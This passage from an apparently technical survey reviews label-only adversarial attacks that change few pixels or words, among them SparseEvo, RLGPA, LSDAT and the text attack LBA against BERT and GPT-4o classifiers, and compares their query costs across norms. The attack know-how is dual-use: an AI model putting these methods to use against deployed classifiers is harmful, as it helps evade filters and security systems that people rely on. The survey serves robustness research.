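| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay, one photograph | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, ten photographs | 36.2% | 91.1% | 43.3% | 71.4% |

With one photograph, GuidedRay had the same outside information as HopSkipJump and Bounce, so its lead over them comes from how it uses the photograph and the labels. On ImageNet, the lead was fairly small after 5,000 queries. Nine more photographs raised GuidedRay's success rate by 31 percentage points, and with 30 photographs it reached 77.4%. The other attacks received only one photograph, so these higher figures measure the value of more target images rather than the strength of the search. GuidedRay with one photograph failed on most ImageNet images, even though the limit was four times that in the ADBA and DPAttack experiments.

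## 2021 to 2026: changing few pixels when only the label is visible

GuidedRay, DPAttack and most of the other attacks since 2018 change nearly every pixel a little. A sparse attack tries to change as few pixels as possible, by any amount, which means minimising the L0 norm. The Pointwise Attack does this by restoring one coordinate at a time, which takes too many queries on an image with 150,528 coordinates. Newer sparse attacks restore coordinates in groups and differ mainly in how they choose each group's size and members.

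### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

Most of these attacks start from an image x′ that already counts as a success. For a targeted attack, this is usually a photograph of the target class, and for an untargeted one, the original image with added noise. A mask v then records which pixels stay changed. If vᵢ is 1, pixel i keeps its value from x′, and if vᵢ is 0, it returns to its value in the original x:

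x̃ᵢ = (1 − vᵢ)xᵢ + vᵢx′ᵢ.

The attacker wants the mask with the fewest 1s for which x̃ is still adversarial. An image with 50,176 pixels has 2^50,176 possible masks.

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) describes minimising the number of changed pixels as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of pixels.

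A small network shows why. Suppose every pixel is 0 in the original image and 1 in the starting image, and take any list of pixel pairs. For each pair (i, j), the network has a ReLU unit that outputs max(0, 1 − vᵢ − vⱼ), which is 1 if the attacker has restored both pixels and 0 otherwise. The network returns the wrong label only if all these outputs are 0, so at least one pixel of every pair has to stay changed. Finding the smallest set of changed pixels is then the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. It stays NP-hard even if the attacker knows the network's weights, so the difficulty doesn't come from seeing only labels.

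NP-hardness describes the worst case. If a classifier added up the effects of the pixels, the attacker could rank the pixels by effect and keep the strongest. Trained networks may behave almost this way. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how a model's scores change when an attacker restores one changed pixel and changes another instead. The change in scores was nearly the sum of the two separate effects, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00.

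### LSDAT borrows details from another image

*LSDAT* (Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues, 2021) introduced an untargeted attack for very small query budgets. The attack splits both the original image and an image of another class into a smooth background and a sparse part that contains edges and other details. It then replaces the original's sparse part with the other image's in a few steps. Before each query, it limits the change to the permitted number of coordinates. If the label stays the same, the attack tries another image, up to 100 in total.

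On ResNet-50, with 1% of the coordinates changed, LSDAT succeeded on 60.6% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 47.0% for the sparse version of GeoDA, which used 500 queries per image. LSDAT's successful attacks took an average of 17.6 queries, but a failed attack uses at least one query for each of the 100 images. Including failures raises the average to at least 50, a tenth of GeoDA's budget. With a looser limit of 4.29% of the coordinates, GeoDA was slightly ahead, at 88.4% against 85.2%.

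The attack can also record which images worked before and try them first. This raised its success rate at the 1% limit to 64.0%. In a separate L2 test, one image of keys accounted for 46.8% of all successful attacks.

LSDAT stops as soon as the label changes, so it doesn't look for the smallest perturbation. It also depends on the label changing within a preset limit, which is much less likely when the attacker needs one particular label.

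### How SparseEvo evolves its masks

Vo and colleagues' attack, SparseEvo, starts with nearly every pixel changed and gradually restores them. It keeps a population of ten masks and repeatedly combines them, as evolutionary algorithms do. It searches only for which pixels to change and takes their colours from the starting image.

1. **Start.** Set the mask to 1 wherever the starting image differs from the original. Make ten copies, and in each one restore a different random set of pixels, equal to 0.4% of the image. Redraw any copy that isn't adversarial.
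2. **Recombine.** Pick two masks at random, leaving out the best one. Build a mixture by taking each entry from one or the other with equal probability. Then restore every pixel in the best mask that the mixture has restored. If the best mask is 11011 and the mixture is 10111, the result is 10011.
3. **Mutate.** Restore a small random share of the pixels that are still changed. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, this share is 0.1%.
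4. **Select.** Query the new image. Its fitness is its L2 distance from the original if it is adversarial, and infinity if it isn't. If this is lower than the fitness of the worst mask in the population, the new mask replaces it.

Vo and colleagues found that using the L2 distance to judge a sparse attack worked better than using the sum of the changes (the L1 norm). The L2 distance favours masks that restore the pixels with the largest differences.

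However, the fitness rule and recombination can matter only near the start. Each new mask only removes changed pixels from the best mask, so every successful one becomes the new best, whichever norm the attack uses. After ten successes, these masks have replaced the starting population, and each contains every changed pixel of the masks that came after it. A mixture of two such masks also contains every changed pixel of the best one, so recombination restores none of those pixels. From then on, the published algorithm restores a random 0.1% of the remaining changed pixels and keeps the result if the label holds. This fits Vo and colleagues' finding that population size made little difference, while the mutation rate mattered more.

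The attack therefore restores fewer pixels per query as it proceeds. It restores about 50 when every pixel of an ImageNet image is still changed and five when 5,000 changed pixels remain.

### SparseEvo against Pointwise

Vo and colleagues tested SparseEvo on 200 ImageNet images, with five target classes for each image in the targeted attacks. They compared it with the Pointwise Attack and with PGD₀, a white-box attack that follows the gradient and limits the number of changed pixels after each step. The table gives the median sparsity (the share of pixels changed) on ResNet-50.

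| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.0016 | 0.0012 | 0.9997 | 0.9975 |
| SparseEvo | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0511 | 0.0076 |

SparseEvo's untargeted result corresponds to about 40 changed pixels, and its final targeted result to about 380. PGD₀, which had no query limit, reached 0.0005 in untargeted attacks and 0.0061 in targeted ones.

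Pointwise made almost no progress in the targeted attacks, partly because Vo and colleagues counted a pixel as changed until all three of its colour values were restored, while Pointwise restores one value at a time. With 10,000 queries, it can restore at most 6.6% of the 150,528 colour values. If these are scattered at random, only 0.066³, or 0.03%, of the pixels have all three values restored, which matches the sparsity of 0.9997 in the table. Counted by colour values instead of pixels, the sparsity would be about 0.93, which is still far worse than SparseEvo's.

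Vo and colleagues also tried restoring several random coordinates per query with Pointwise. The table gives the mean sparsity for 100 targeted ImageNet attacks.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one coordinate per query | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pointwise, groups of 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Pointwise, groups of 32 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
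| Pointwise, groups of 128 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| SparseEvo | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The Pointwise version with groups of 128 was the fastest at first, but the versions with groups of 8 and 32 had overtaken it by the end. Early on, most of the changed pixels are unnecessary, so the attack can restore a large group without losing the label. Later, almost every large group contains at least one pixel that the attack needs, so most queries fail. SparseEvo avoids this by making its groups smaller over time. It also restores whole pixels, which accounts for part of its lead under this way of counting.

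The results on CIFAR-10 were closer. After 200 queries in untargeted attacks, SparseEvo had changed a median of five pixels and Pointwise eight. In targeted attacks, SparseEvo also did better than PGD₀, with a median sparsity of 0.025 after 2,000 queries compared with 0.070 for PGD₀, so PGD₀ is not the best that a white-box attacker can do.

### Vision transformers

Vo and colleagues also attacked ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and compared it with ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. The table shows the share of images each model still classified correctly. The sparsity limit was 0.004 (200 pixels) for untargeted attacks and 0.02 (about 1,000 pixels) for targeted ones. For targeted attacks, an image counts as correctly classified whenever the attack failed to reach the target class.

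| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SparseEvo, untargeted, 2,000 queries | 5% | 25% |
| SparseEvo, untargeted, 5,000 queries | 0% | 7% |
| PGD₀, untargeted | 0% | 14% |
| SparseEvo, targeted, 10,000 queries | 66.8% | 20% |
| SparseEvo, targeted, 20,000 queries | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀, targeted | 2.0% | 4.4% |

The transformer was harder to fool than ResNet-50 with an untargeted attack, but much easier after 10,000 queries of a targeted attack. After 20,000 targeted queries, the two were equally easy to fool. Testing at only one query budget could therefore have suggested either that ResNet-50 is more robust to targeted attacks or that the two models are equally robust.

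### RLGPA chooses how to group the coordinates

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) also restores groups whose size is proportional to the number of coordinates still changed, but it chooses the members of each group more carefully. It treats the three colour values of a pixel as separate coordinates. Each group can contain about 0.4%, 0.2% or 0.1% of the coordinates still changed, which is roughly 600, 300 or 150 at the start of an ImageNet attack and four, two or one when 1,000 remain.

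The attack has three rules for forming the groups and deciding which to test first:

- **Primary** sorts the coordinates by how much they differ from the original, puts similar ones together, and starts with the smallest differences.
- **Safe** forms groups at random and starts with those that have the largest average difference.
- **Memory** starts with the groups whose coordinates have the best record in earlier tests on the same image.

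Zhou and colleagues allow seven combinations of rule and group size. In each round, RLGPA picks one combination, divides all the remaining coordinates into groups, and tests up to 32 groups with one query each. It keeps a restoration if the label does not change and undoes it otherwise.

A small neural network makes these choices. It estimates how useful each combination will be, based on 56 numbers that describe the attack's progress, such as the share of coordinates still changed, the remaining budget and the recent success of each combination. The network learns by reinforcement learning during the attack, with rewards for restoring coordinates, and keeps what it has learned for the next image.

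The Memory rule chooses the coordinates with the best record, which means those with the fewest failures. RLGPA never changes a coordinate again once it has restored it, so the remaining coordinates can only have failures on their record. When the groups have shrunk to a single coordinate, the rule tries every remaining coordinate before it repeats any, much like a full pass of the Pointwise Attack. Primary and Safe rank coordinates by the size of their change, so after 32 failures they would start again with the same ones. This probably explains why Memory worked best late in the attack, when it restored 0.459 coordinates per query, compared with 0.096 for Safe and 0.038 for Primary.

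### RLGPA's results

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on 200 ImageNet images for each goal. The table shows how often each attack reached a sparsity of 0.005 or less.

| Model and goal | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 2,000 | 68.5% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 5,000 | 72.0% | 99.5% |
| ViT, untargeted | 2,000 | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| ViT, untargeted | 5,000 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
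| ResNet-50, targeted | 10,000 | 11.5% | 27.0% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 20,000 | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| ViT, targeted | 10,000 | 14.0% | 49.0% |
| ViT, targeted | 20,000 | 15.5% | 73.0% |

RLGPA leads in every case except untargeted attacks on ViT with 2,000 queries. Its lead depends on the sparsity limit. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries, the lead is 46.5 percentage points at a limit of 0.005 but 17 points at 0.01 (88.5% against 71.5%). SparseEvo's median sparsity in this test was 0.0070, so many of its attacks fell between the two limits.

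The way of counting also favours RLGPA. Zhou and colleagues calculate sparsity by dividing the number of changed coordinates by 150,528. SparseEvo always changes all three values of a pixel together, so its sparsity is the same whether one counts pixels or coordinates. RLGPA can restore one or two of the three values. Its median sparsity of 0.0034 in this test means about 512 changed coordinates, which could belong to between 171 and 512 pixels. SparseEvo's median corresponds to 351 pixels. RLGPA therefore changes fewer coordinates, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it changes fewer pixels.

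In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, SparseEvo reached a sparsity of 0.05 for 90% of the images, compared with 24% for RLGPA. With 2,000 queries, RLGPA overtook it, at 99% against 95%. Group size is a likely reason for SparseEvo's lead at 1,000 queries. To reduce the changed coordinates from 3,072 to 5% of that number, RLGPA needs about 630 successful queries even if it always uses its largest groups, and about 1,080 with the middle size. SparseEvo needs about 300, because it restores 1% of the remaining pixels per query in Vo and colleagues' settings.

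### How much the learning contributes

Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the combination on 100 targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with 2,000 queries each. The learned planner reached a sparsity of 0.01 on 59% of the images and changed a median of 24.5 coordinates. Always using Memory with middle-sized groups reached that sparsity on 57% and changed a median of 25.5. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the planner is not significantly better than this fixed rule (p = 0.85).

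The network does learn from practice. In a separate test on 20 images, the untrained planner left a median of 165 coordinates changed, and after practising on 40 other images it left 23. When the planner had to start afresh on every image, its success rate fell to 21%. Choosing combinations at random was also significantly worse than using the learned planner, with a 46% success rate. But an attacker who already knows that Memory is a good rule needs neither the network nor the practice attacks.

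Forming new groups in every round mattered much more. When RLGPA kept its initial groups, the median rose from 24.5 to 128 coordinates. With fixed groups, as in Pointwise with groups of 128, one necessary coordinate prevents the attack from restoring any of the others in its group.

### Checking the baselines

Zhou and colleagues also ran Pointwise, but their figures don't match the original algorithm. For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, they report a median sparsity of 0.7464 after 10,000 queries. If the starting photograph differed from the original image in every coordinate, Pointwise must have restored about 38,000 coordinates, or nearly four per query. Even if it restored whole pixels, it must have restored about 12,700 of them, which is still more than one per query.

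Between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, the median fell to 0.6564, a further 13,500 coordinates. Any coordinates that were equal in both images from the start can't explain this later drop. An attack that restores one coordinate per query can restore at most 10,000 over this interval, so the baseline must have restored several at once. The paper describes Pointwise only as greedily testing restorations and doesn't give a group size. Restoring several coordinates at once makes the baseline stronger than the original Pointwise Attack, so RLGPA's lead over the original would be even larger in targeted attacks.

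Published tests disagree on whether Pointwise or SparseEvo is better at untargeted attacks. Vo and colleagues found SparseEvo ahead on a ResNet-18 network. Zhou and colleagues tested the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 and found Pointwise ahead. Pointwise succeeded on 91% of the images after 200 queries, compared with 85% for SparseEvo, and on 96% after 500, compared with 86%. The medians were 0.0059 for Pointwise and 0.0215 for SparseEvo at both query limits.

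The two papers report similar medians for Pointwise, 18 coordinates in Zhou and colleagues' test and eight pixels, or 24 coordinates, in Vo and colleagues' earlier test. Their medians for SparseEvo differ more, at 22 and five pixels. SparseEvo's untargeted median on ImageNet is also about three times as high in Zhou and colleagues' test as in Vo and colleagues'. A different starting image could explain this, since Vo and colleagues found that salt-and-pepper noise worked better than other kinds. RLGPA's lead in untargeted attacks is therefore less certain than its lead in targeted ones, where the two papers report similar results for SparseEvo after 20,000 queries (0.0070 and 0.0076).

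### What the missing scores and gradients cost

An attacker who sees scores doesn't need to start from an adversarial image. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) chooses the number of pixels in advance, places them at random, and sets each colour channel to its minimum or maximum. In each step, it moves some of the pixels and gives them new colours. It keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls relative to that of the highest-scoring other class.

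This wouldn't work with labels alone, because every unsuccessful set of 50 pixels would give the same result. SparseEvo and RLGPA therefore have to start with thousands of changed pixels and spend most of their queries removing them. They also keep the colours of the starting image, which may be less effective than the extreme colours that Sparse-RS uses. Even the best possible mask might then contain more pixels than necessary.

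In untargeted attacks on VGG-16, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image by changing 150 pixels (0.3% of the image), with a median of 25 queries and a mean of 171. With 50 pixels and up to 10,000 queries, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 4.2%. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly without an attack, so Sparse-RS fooled it on roughly 94% of those. With the same number of changed coordinates, RLGPA succeeded on 76.5% of images after 2,000 queries and 89.0% after 5,000. The tests used different images, but they suggest that an untargeted attack that sees only labels can change almost as few pixels if it makes many more queries.

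BruSLeAttack (2024), by the three researchers who developed SparseEvo, is also score-based and uses a Bayesian search. Zhou and colleagues left both score-based attacks out of their comparison because scores give an attacker much more information than labels do.

White-box attacks can succeed while changing far fewer coordinates. σ-zero uses gradients to minimise a smooth approximation of the number of changed coordinates. Zhou and colleagues extended it to targeted attacks, and on ResNet-50 it reached a median sparsity of 0.0009. RLGPA reached 0.0034 after 20,000 queries, so it changed nearly four times as many coordinates. With sparsity limited to 0.001, σ-zero succeeded on 60.5% of the images and RLGPA on 3.5%.

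RLGPA's median was slightly better than PGD₀'s (0.0037) in the same test, and both papers present their attacks as competitive with white-box ones. Whether they are depends heavily on the white-box attack chosen for comparison. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 50 pixels changed and 10,000 steps each. PGD₀ left ResNet-50 with 48.2% accuracy, while σ-zero left it with 5.7% and Sparse-RS with 5.3%. PGD₀'s performance also depends on its settings. In Croce and colleagues' test, it left ResNet-50 with 18.8% accuracy under the same 50-pixel limit.

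Sparse-RS did about as well there as σ-zero, even though it uses no gradients. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that, on ImageNet models, the predicted effect of changing a pixel had a correlation of between −0.21 and 0.04 with the actual effect. Gradients still helped on some networks. On the transformer XCiT, the strongest white-box attack in the standard test suite left 30.5% accuracy, compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS. Losing access to a model's scores can therefore weaken a sparse attack more than losing access to its gradients.

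### Changing few words

Attacks on text are sparse because an attacker can't change every word by a tiny amount. The usual attack replaces words with synonyms until a classifier returns a different label, for example "negative" instead of "positive" for a film review. The share of replaced words corresponds to the share of changed pixels in an image attack.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind designed for small query budgets. Like SparseEvo, the attack starts with a heavily changed input.

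1. **Start.** Replace random words with random synonyms until the label changes. Then put back some of the original words.
2. **Propose.** Pick one of the changed positions at random and insert another synonym.
3. **Filter.** Without querying the model, rate the new text by its similarity to the original, the number of changed words, its grammar and its fluency. Also take into account how often changes at this position have led to a wrong label before. Drop most of the texts that score poorly.
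4. **Query.** Send the remaining ones to the model. If the label is wrong, try to put back more of the original words.

An image attack like RLGPA queries the model with every candidate it generates. LBA can reject many candidates without a query because it uses separate software to score text quality. It can also change the same position again, whereas Pointwise doesn't revisit a pixel it has restored.

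Guo and colleagues attacked BERT, a widely used language model, with 500 texts from each of four collections. The table gives the average share of words changed by LBA and by the best of four earlier attacks that use only labels. All five attacks had the same success rates, from 78% to over 99%, because they used the same method to find their first adversarial text.

| Collection | Average length | Queries | Best earlier attack | LBA |
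|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 20 words | 50 | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| MR | 20 words | 150 | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| AG (news) | 43 words | 100 | 25.4% | 14.3% |
| AG | 43 words | 300 | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 words | 200 | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| Yelp | 152 words | 600 | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 215 words | 400 | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | 215 words | 1,000 | 8.8% | 3.7% |

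For an IMDB review of average length, LBA changed about nine words with 400 queries, while the best earlier attack changed about 30. With more queries, the earlier attacks nearly matched LBA on the short texts but not on the long ones, probably because a long text has many more combinations of positions to try.

Access to scores helped less here than in the image attacks. TextFooler, a score-based attack, ranks words by their effect on the score and replaces them one by one. With 1,000 queries on IMDB, it succeeded on 75.0% of the texts and changed 5.4% of the words, while LBA succeeded on 93.3% and changed 3.7%. TextFooler starts from the original text, so it may run out of queries before the label changes. Replacing many words at random produces a wrong label quickly, and only a few hundred words in a review then have to be restored.

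Large language models were sometimes harder to attack than BERT and sometimes easier. On Yelp, with 200 queries per review, the attacks found an adversarial text for 50.7% of the reviews when GPT-4o was the classifier, compared with 97.1% for BERT, and LBA had to change 22.3% of the words to fool GPT-4o. On the short MR reviews, with 50 queries each, the open-source model Vicuna was easier to fool than BERT. The attacks succeeded on 96.6% of the texts for Vicuna and 90.7% for BERT, and LBA changed 11.4% of the words for Vicuna and 14.0% for BERT.

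Changing only a few words can still change a text's meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge 50 of LBA's adversarial texts from each of two collections. The volunteers chose the original label for 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the much shorter MR reviews. The new words may have changed the opinion expressed in some of the short reviews, so the model's new label wasn't necessarily a mistake.

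## How the choice of norm changes the number of queries

With images, unlike text, the attacker can choose whether to limit the number of changed coordinates (L0), the length of the whole perturbation (L2) or the largest single change (L∞). This choice determines what the attacker searches for and how much information each label provides, so the query count for one norm doesn't reliably predict the count for another.

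### A direction, a pattern of signs or a subset

In the four-coordinate example used for RayS, changing the coordinates by a, b, c and d alters the label when 3a + b − 2c − d reaches 0.7. The boundary is flat, with normal (3, 1, −2, −1). The smallest perturbation that alters the label is different for each norm.

| Norm | Smallest perturbation | Size in that norm |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.14, 0.05, −0.09, −0.05) | 0.18 |
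| L∞ | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| L0 | (0.23, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

For L2, the attacker needs the direction of the normal to the decision boundary. For L∞, the signs of its entries are enough, and for L0 the attacker needs to know which entries are largest.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the corresponding steps for a white-box attacker with gradient w and size limit ε. The best step is εw/‖w‖ for L2 and ε · sign(w) for L∞. For the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, it puts all of ε on the coordinate with the largest gradient. A single formula covers these cases. The Lp norm of a perturbation δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the best change to coordinate i is proportional to

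sign(wᵢ) · |wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)).

For p = 2, this is the gradient itself. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero, so only the signs of the gradient's entries matter. As p approaches 1, the largest entry outweighs all the others.

The L0 norm doesn't fit this formula. It counts each changed coordinate once, however far it moves, so the attacker can use the full range of pixel values. The best coordinates to change therefore depend on the original image. If the first coordinate in the example starts at 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, which contributes 0.3 of the required 0.7. The attacker must then change a second coordinate, for example by lowering the third by 0.2. The pixel range has a similar effect in L1. Croce and Hein calculate that the best step at the usual L1 limit of 12 changes more than 24 coordinates of a random image on average, rather than one.

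L0 isn't harder because it has more candidates. An ImageNet image has about 2^1,195 subsets of 100 coordinates, but 2^150,528 patterns of signs.

### What a label reveals in each search

The label of a small probe near the boundary shows whether the probe moved along the normal or against it. This is true whichever norm the attacker minimises, so HopSkipJump and GeoDA estimate the normal the same way for every norm they support. But errors in the estimate matter more in some norms than in others.

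Suppose the estimate has a cosine of 0.02 with the true normal, as it does after 100 probes on an ImageNet image. On a flat boundary, an L2 attack that follows the estimate produces a perturbation 50 times as long as necessary. If the entries of the normal follow a bell curve, an L∞ attack that uses only the estimate's signs also produces one 50 times as large as necessary. An L0 attack does worse. If changing the 100 best coordinates by a fixed amount would be enough, an attack that chooses coordinates from the estimate must change about 7,900, or 79 times as many. It needs the extra coordinates to make up for poor choices, and each one has a smaller estimated effect than the last.

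This calculation is also too favourable to L0, because it assumes that the boundary stays flat over large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that gradients poorly predict the effects of such changes on ImageNet models. Croce and colleagues note that projected gradient descent estimates robustness accurately in L2 and L∞ but not in L0, where the permitted perturbations form a discrete set.

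A slightly better direction reaches the decision boundary at a slightly shorter distance, which the attacker can detect with one query. In a sparse attack, swapping one changed coordinate for a slightly better one leaves the number of changes the same and usually the label too, so the attacker can't tell that the subset has improved. Label-only sparse attacks such as SparseEvo therefore test whole subsets. If the label reverts after the attacker restores a group of coordinates to their original values, at least one of those changes was necessary, but the attacker doesn't know which or how close the image came to staying adversarial.

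### Why a limit in one norm doesn't convert into another

Consider two perturbations of an ImageNet image.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 coordinates changed by 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All 150,528 changed by 2/255 | 150,528 | 3.04 | 0.0078 |

The second is smaller in L2 and L∞ but about 1,500 times as large in L0. If a perturbation δ changes k coordinates, its norms obey

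‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖∞.

No coordinate can change by more than 1, so k, the number of changed coordinates, is also at least ‖δ‖₂². A perturbation with an L2 norm of 5 can therefore change between 25 and 150,528 coordinates, and its L∞ norm can be between 0.013 and 1.

These ranges are too wide to convert query counts from one norm to another. For example, an attacker who has only L2 results for HopSkipJump can't tell how many queries it needs to reach an L∞ limit of 0.05. A perturbation always exceeds that limit if its L2 norm is above 19.4 and always meets it if its L2 norm is 0.05 or less, but between those values it could do either. In the ImageNet test by Chen and colleagues, the median L2 distance of untargeted attacks was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. Both medians fall between the two values, so the attack could need fewer than 1,000 queries or more than 20,000.

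The usual limits on perturbation size aren't equivalent across norms. Croce and Hein give them as 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. Changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of 96, far above the other two limits.

*On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) introduced ZO-ADMM, an attack with score-based and decision-based versions, and shows how much the result depends on the norm. The table gives the average perturbation sizes on MNIST when the score-based version minimised each norm in turn.

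| Norm minimised | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 18.5 | 12.6 | 9.72 |
| L1 | 465 | 10.5 | 2.71 |
| L2 | 483 | 22.09 | 1.93 |

The L2 figure of 9.72 in the first row can't be right. If the attack changed an average of 18.5 pixels by at most 1 each, the average L2 norm can't exceed √18.5, or about 4.3. The figure is probably a squared norm. The inequalities are too loose for converting query counts, but we can use them to detect errors like this one.

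The second row shows that L1 can be a poor substitute for L0. ZO-ADMM's L1 version changed 465 of the 784 pixels, 25 times as many as its L0 version. *SparseFool* (2018) describes this substitution as the most common way to avoid the NP-hard L0 problem, because minimising L1 is convex when the boundary is flat.

### HopSkipJump in L2 and L∞

The main difference between HopSkipJump's two versions is that the L2 version steps along the estimated normal, while the L∞ version steps along its signs. The L∞ version then clips every coordinate's change to a common limit, which it lowers until the image reaches the boundary. It also needs a more precise binary search, which takes 35 queries on an ImageNet image instead of 26.

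L2 and L∞ distances have different scales, so each is best compared with the distance a white-box attack reaches in the same norm. Chen and colleagues report these white-box distances for targeted attacks, using the Carlini and Wagner attack for L2 and the basic iterative method, which repeats small steps along the gradient's signs, for L∞. The table shows HopSkipJump's median distances.

| Targeted attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | White-box average |
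|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 | 0.01 |

After 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median distance was 1.2 times the white-box average in L2 and twice the average in L∞. On ImageNet, it was 40 times the average in L2 and 22 times in L∞. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either norm consistently needs more queries. The comparison is rough because it sets medians against averages and the two white-box attacks may not be equally strong.

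The norm had a larger effect on how the other attacks compared. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 20,000 queries, Opt-Attack and the Boundary Attack reached similar L2 distances, 0.29 and 0.27. Opt-Attack's L∞ distance was nearly four times the Boundary Attack's (0.073 versus 0.019).

### GeoDA in L2, L∞ and L1

Rahmati and colleagues also used one estimate of the normal to the decision boundary for several norms. Their attack, GeoDA, moves the input along the estimated normal for L2 and along the vector of its components' signs for L∞. The table gives median distances for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50.

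| Version | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, full space | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| L2, low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| L∞, full space | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| L∞, low frequencies | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

How much a technique helps can depend heavily on the norm. After 20,000 queries, using low frequencies had reduced the L2 distance by only 5% but the L∞ distance by about two thirds.

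The low-frequency L∞ attack also did well in L2. Even if it changed every coordinate by 0.003, the perturbation's L2 norm would be only about 1.2, close to the 1.01 that the L2 version reached. In the full space, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 3.5, compared with 1.06 for the L2 version.

GeoDA's sparse version uses L1 as a substitute for L0. It runs the L2 attack to find a boundary point near the original and estimates the boundary's normal there. It then ranks the coordinates by the size of their entries in this estimate and pushes the top k to their extreme values. A binary search finds the smallest k that crosses the estimated flat boundary, without querying the model. Rahmati and colleagues aim slightly beyond this boundary, which makes the attack succeed more often but changes more coordinates.

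| Attack | Queries | Success | Median share of coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GeoDA | 500 | 88.4% | 4.29% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 2,000 | 90.3% | 3.04% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 10,000 | 91.2% | 2.36% |
| SparseFool (white-box) | – | 100% | 0.23% |

Increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 20,000 reduced the number of changed coordinates by a factor of only 1.8. In the full space, the same increase reduced the L2 distance by a factor of 11 and the L∞ distance by a factor of 6. But the attacks also differ in method. The L2 and L∞ versions correct their estimates over many rounds, while the sparse version chooses its coordinates once and never checks whether it could restore some of them.

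### Do sparse attacks need more queries?

*Brusleattack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) describes the sparse problem as less well understood than the dense one. The published query counts are weak evidence for the common claim that sparse attacks also need more queries, because they come from attacks with different goals. The sparse attacks SparseEvo and RLGPA used up to 20,000 queries per image in targeted attacks, while the dense attack RayS typically needed about 300 in untargeted ones.

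Whether an attack is targeted or untargeted can affect the number of queries more than the choice of norm does. On ImageNet, the decision-based version of ZO-ADMM needed 11,742 queries for untargeted attacks and 1.52 million for targeted ones, a factor of about 130, although both minimised L2. Each count covers the queries needed to reach the distance at which a score-based attack first succeeded, and that distance may differ between targeted and untargeted attacks. The gap is similar within L0. On ResNet-50, SparseEvo's targeted attacks still changed nearly ten times as many pixels after 20,000 queries as its untargeted attacks did after 2,000.

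Input size affects both dense and sparse attacks. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted L2 perturbations changed a typical coordinate by about two grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. CornerSearch, a sparse attack, uses 1,568 queries to test single pixels on MNIST and about 401,000 on ImageNet. The high count comes from the method rather than the norm, because Sparse-RS, another sparse attack, skips these tests and can succeed on ImageNet with a few dozen queries. Both sparse attacks use scores, so their query counts are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with labels alone.

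The starting point matters too, especially for SparseEvo and RLGPA, which can't adjust the starting image's colours as an L2 attack can. The task also changes depending on whether the attack's limit is counted in pixels or coordinates. In Croce and colleagues' tests, Sparse-RS raised ResNet-50's error rate to 95.8% when it could change 50 pixels, but to 88.8% when it could change 50 coordinates.

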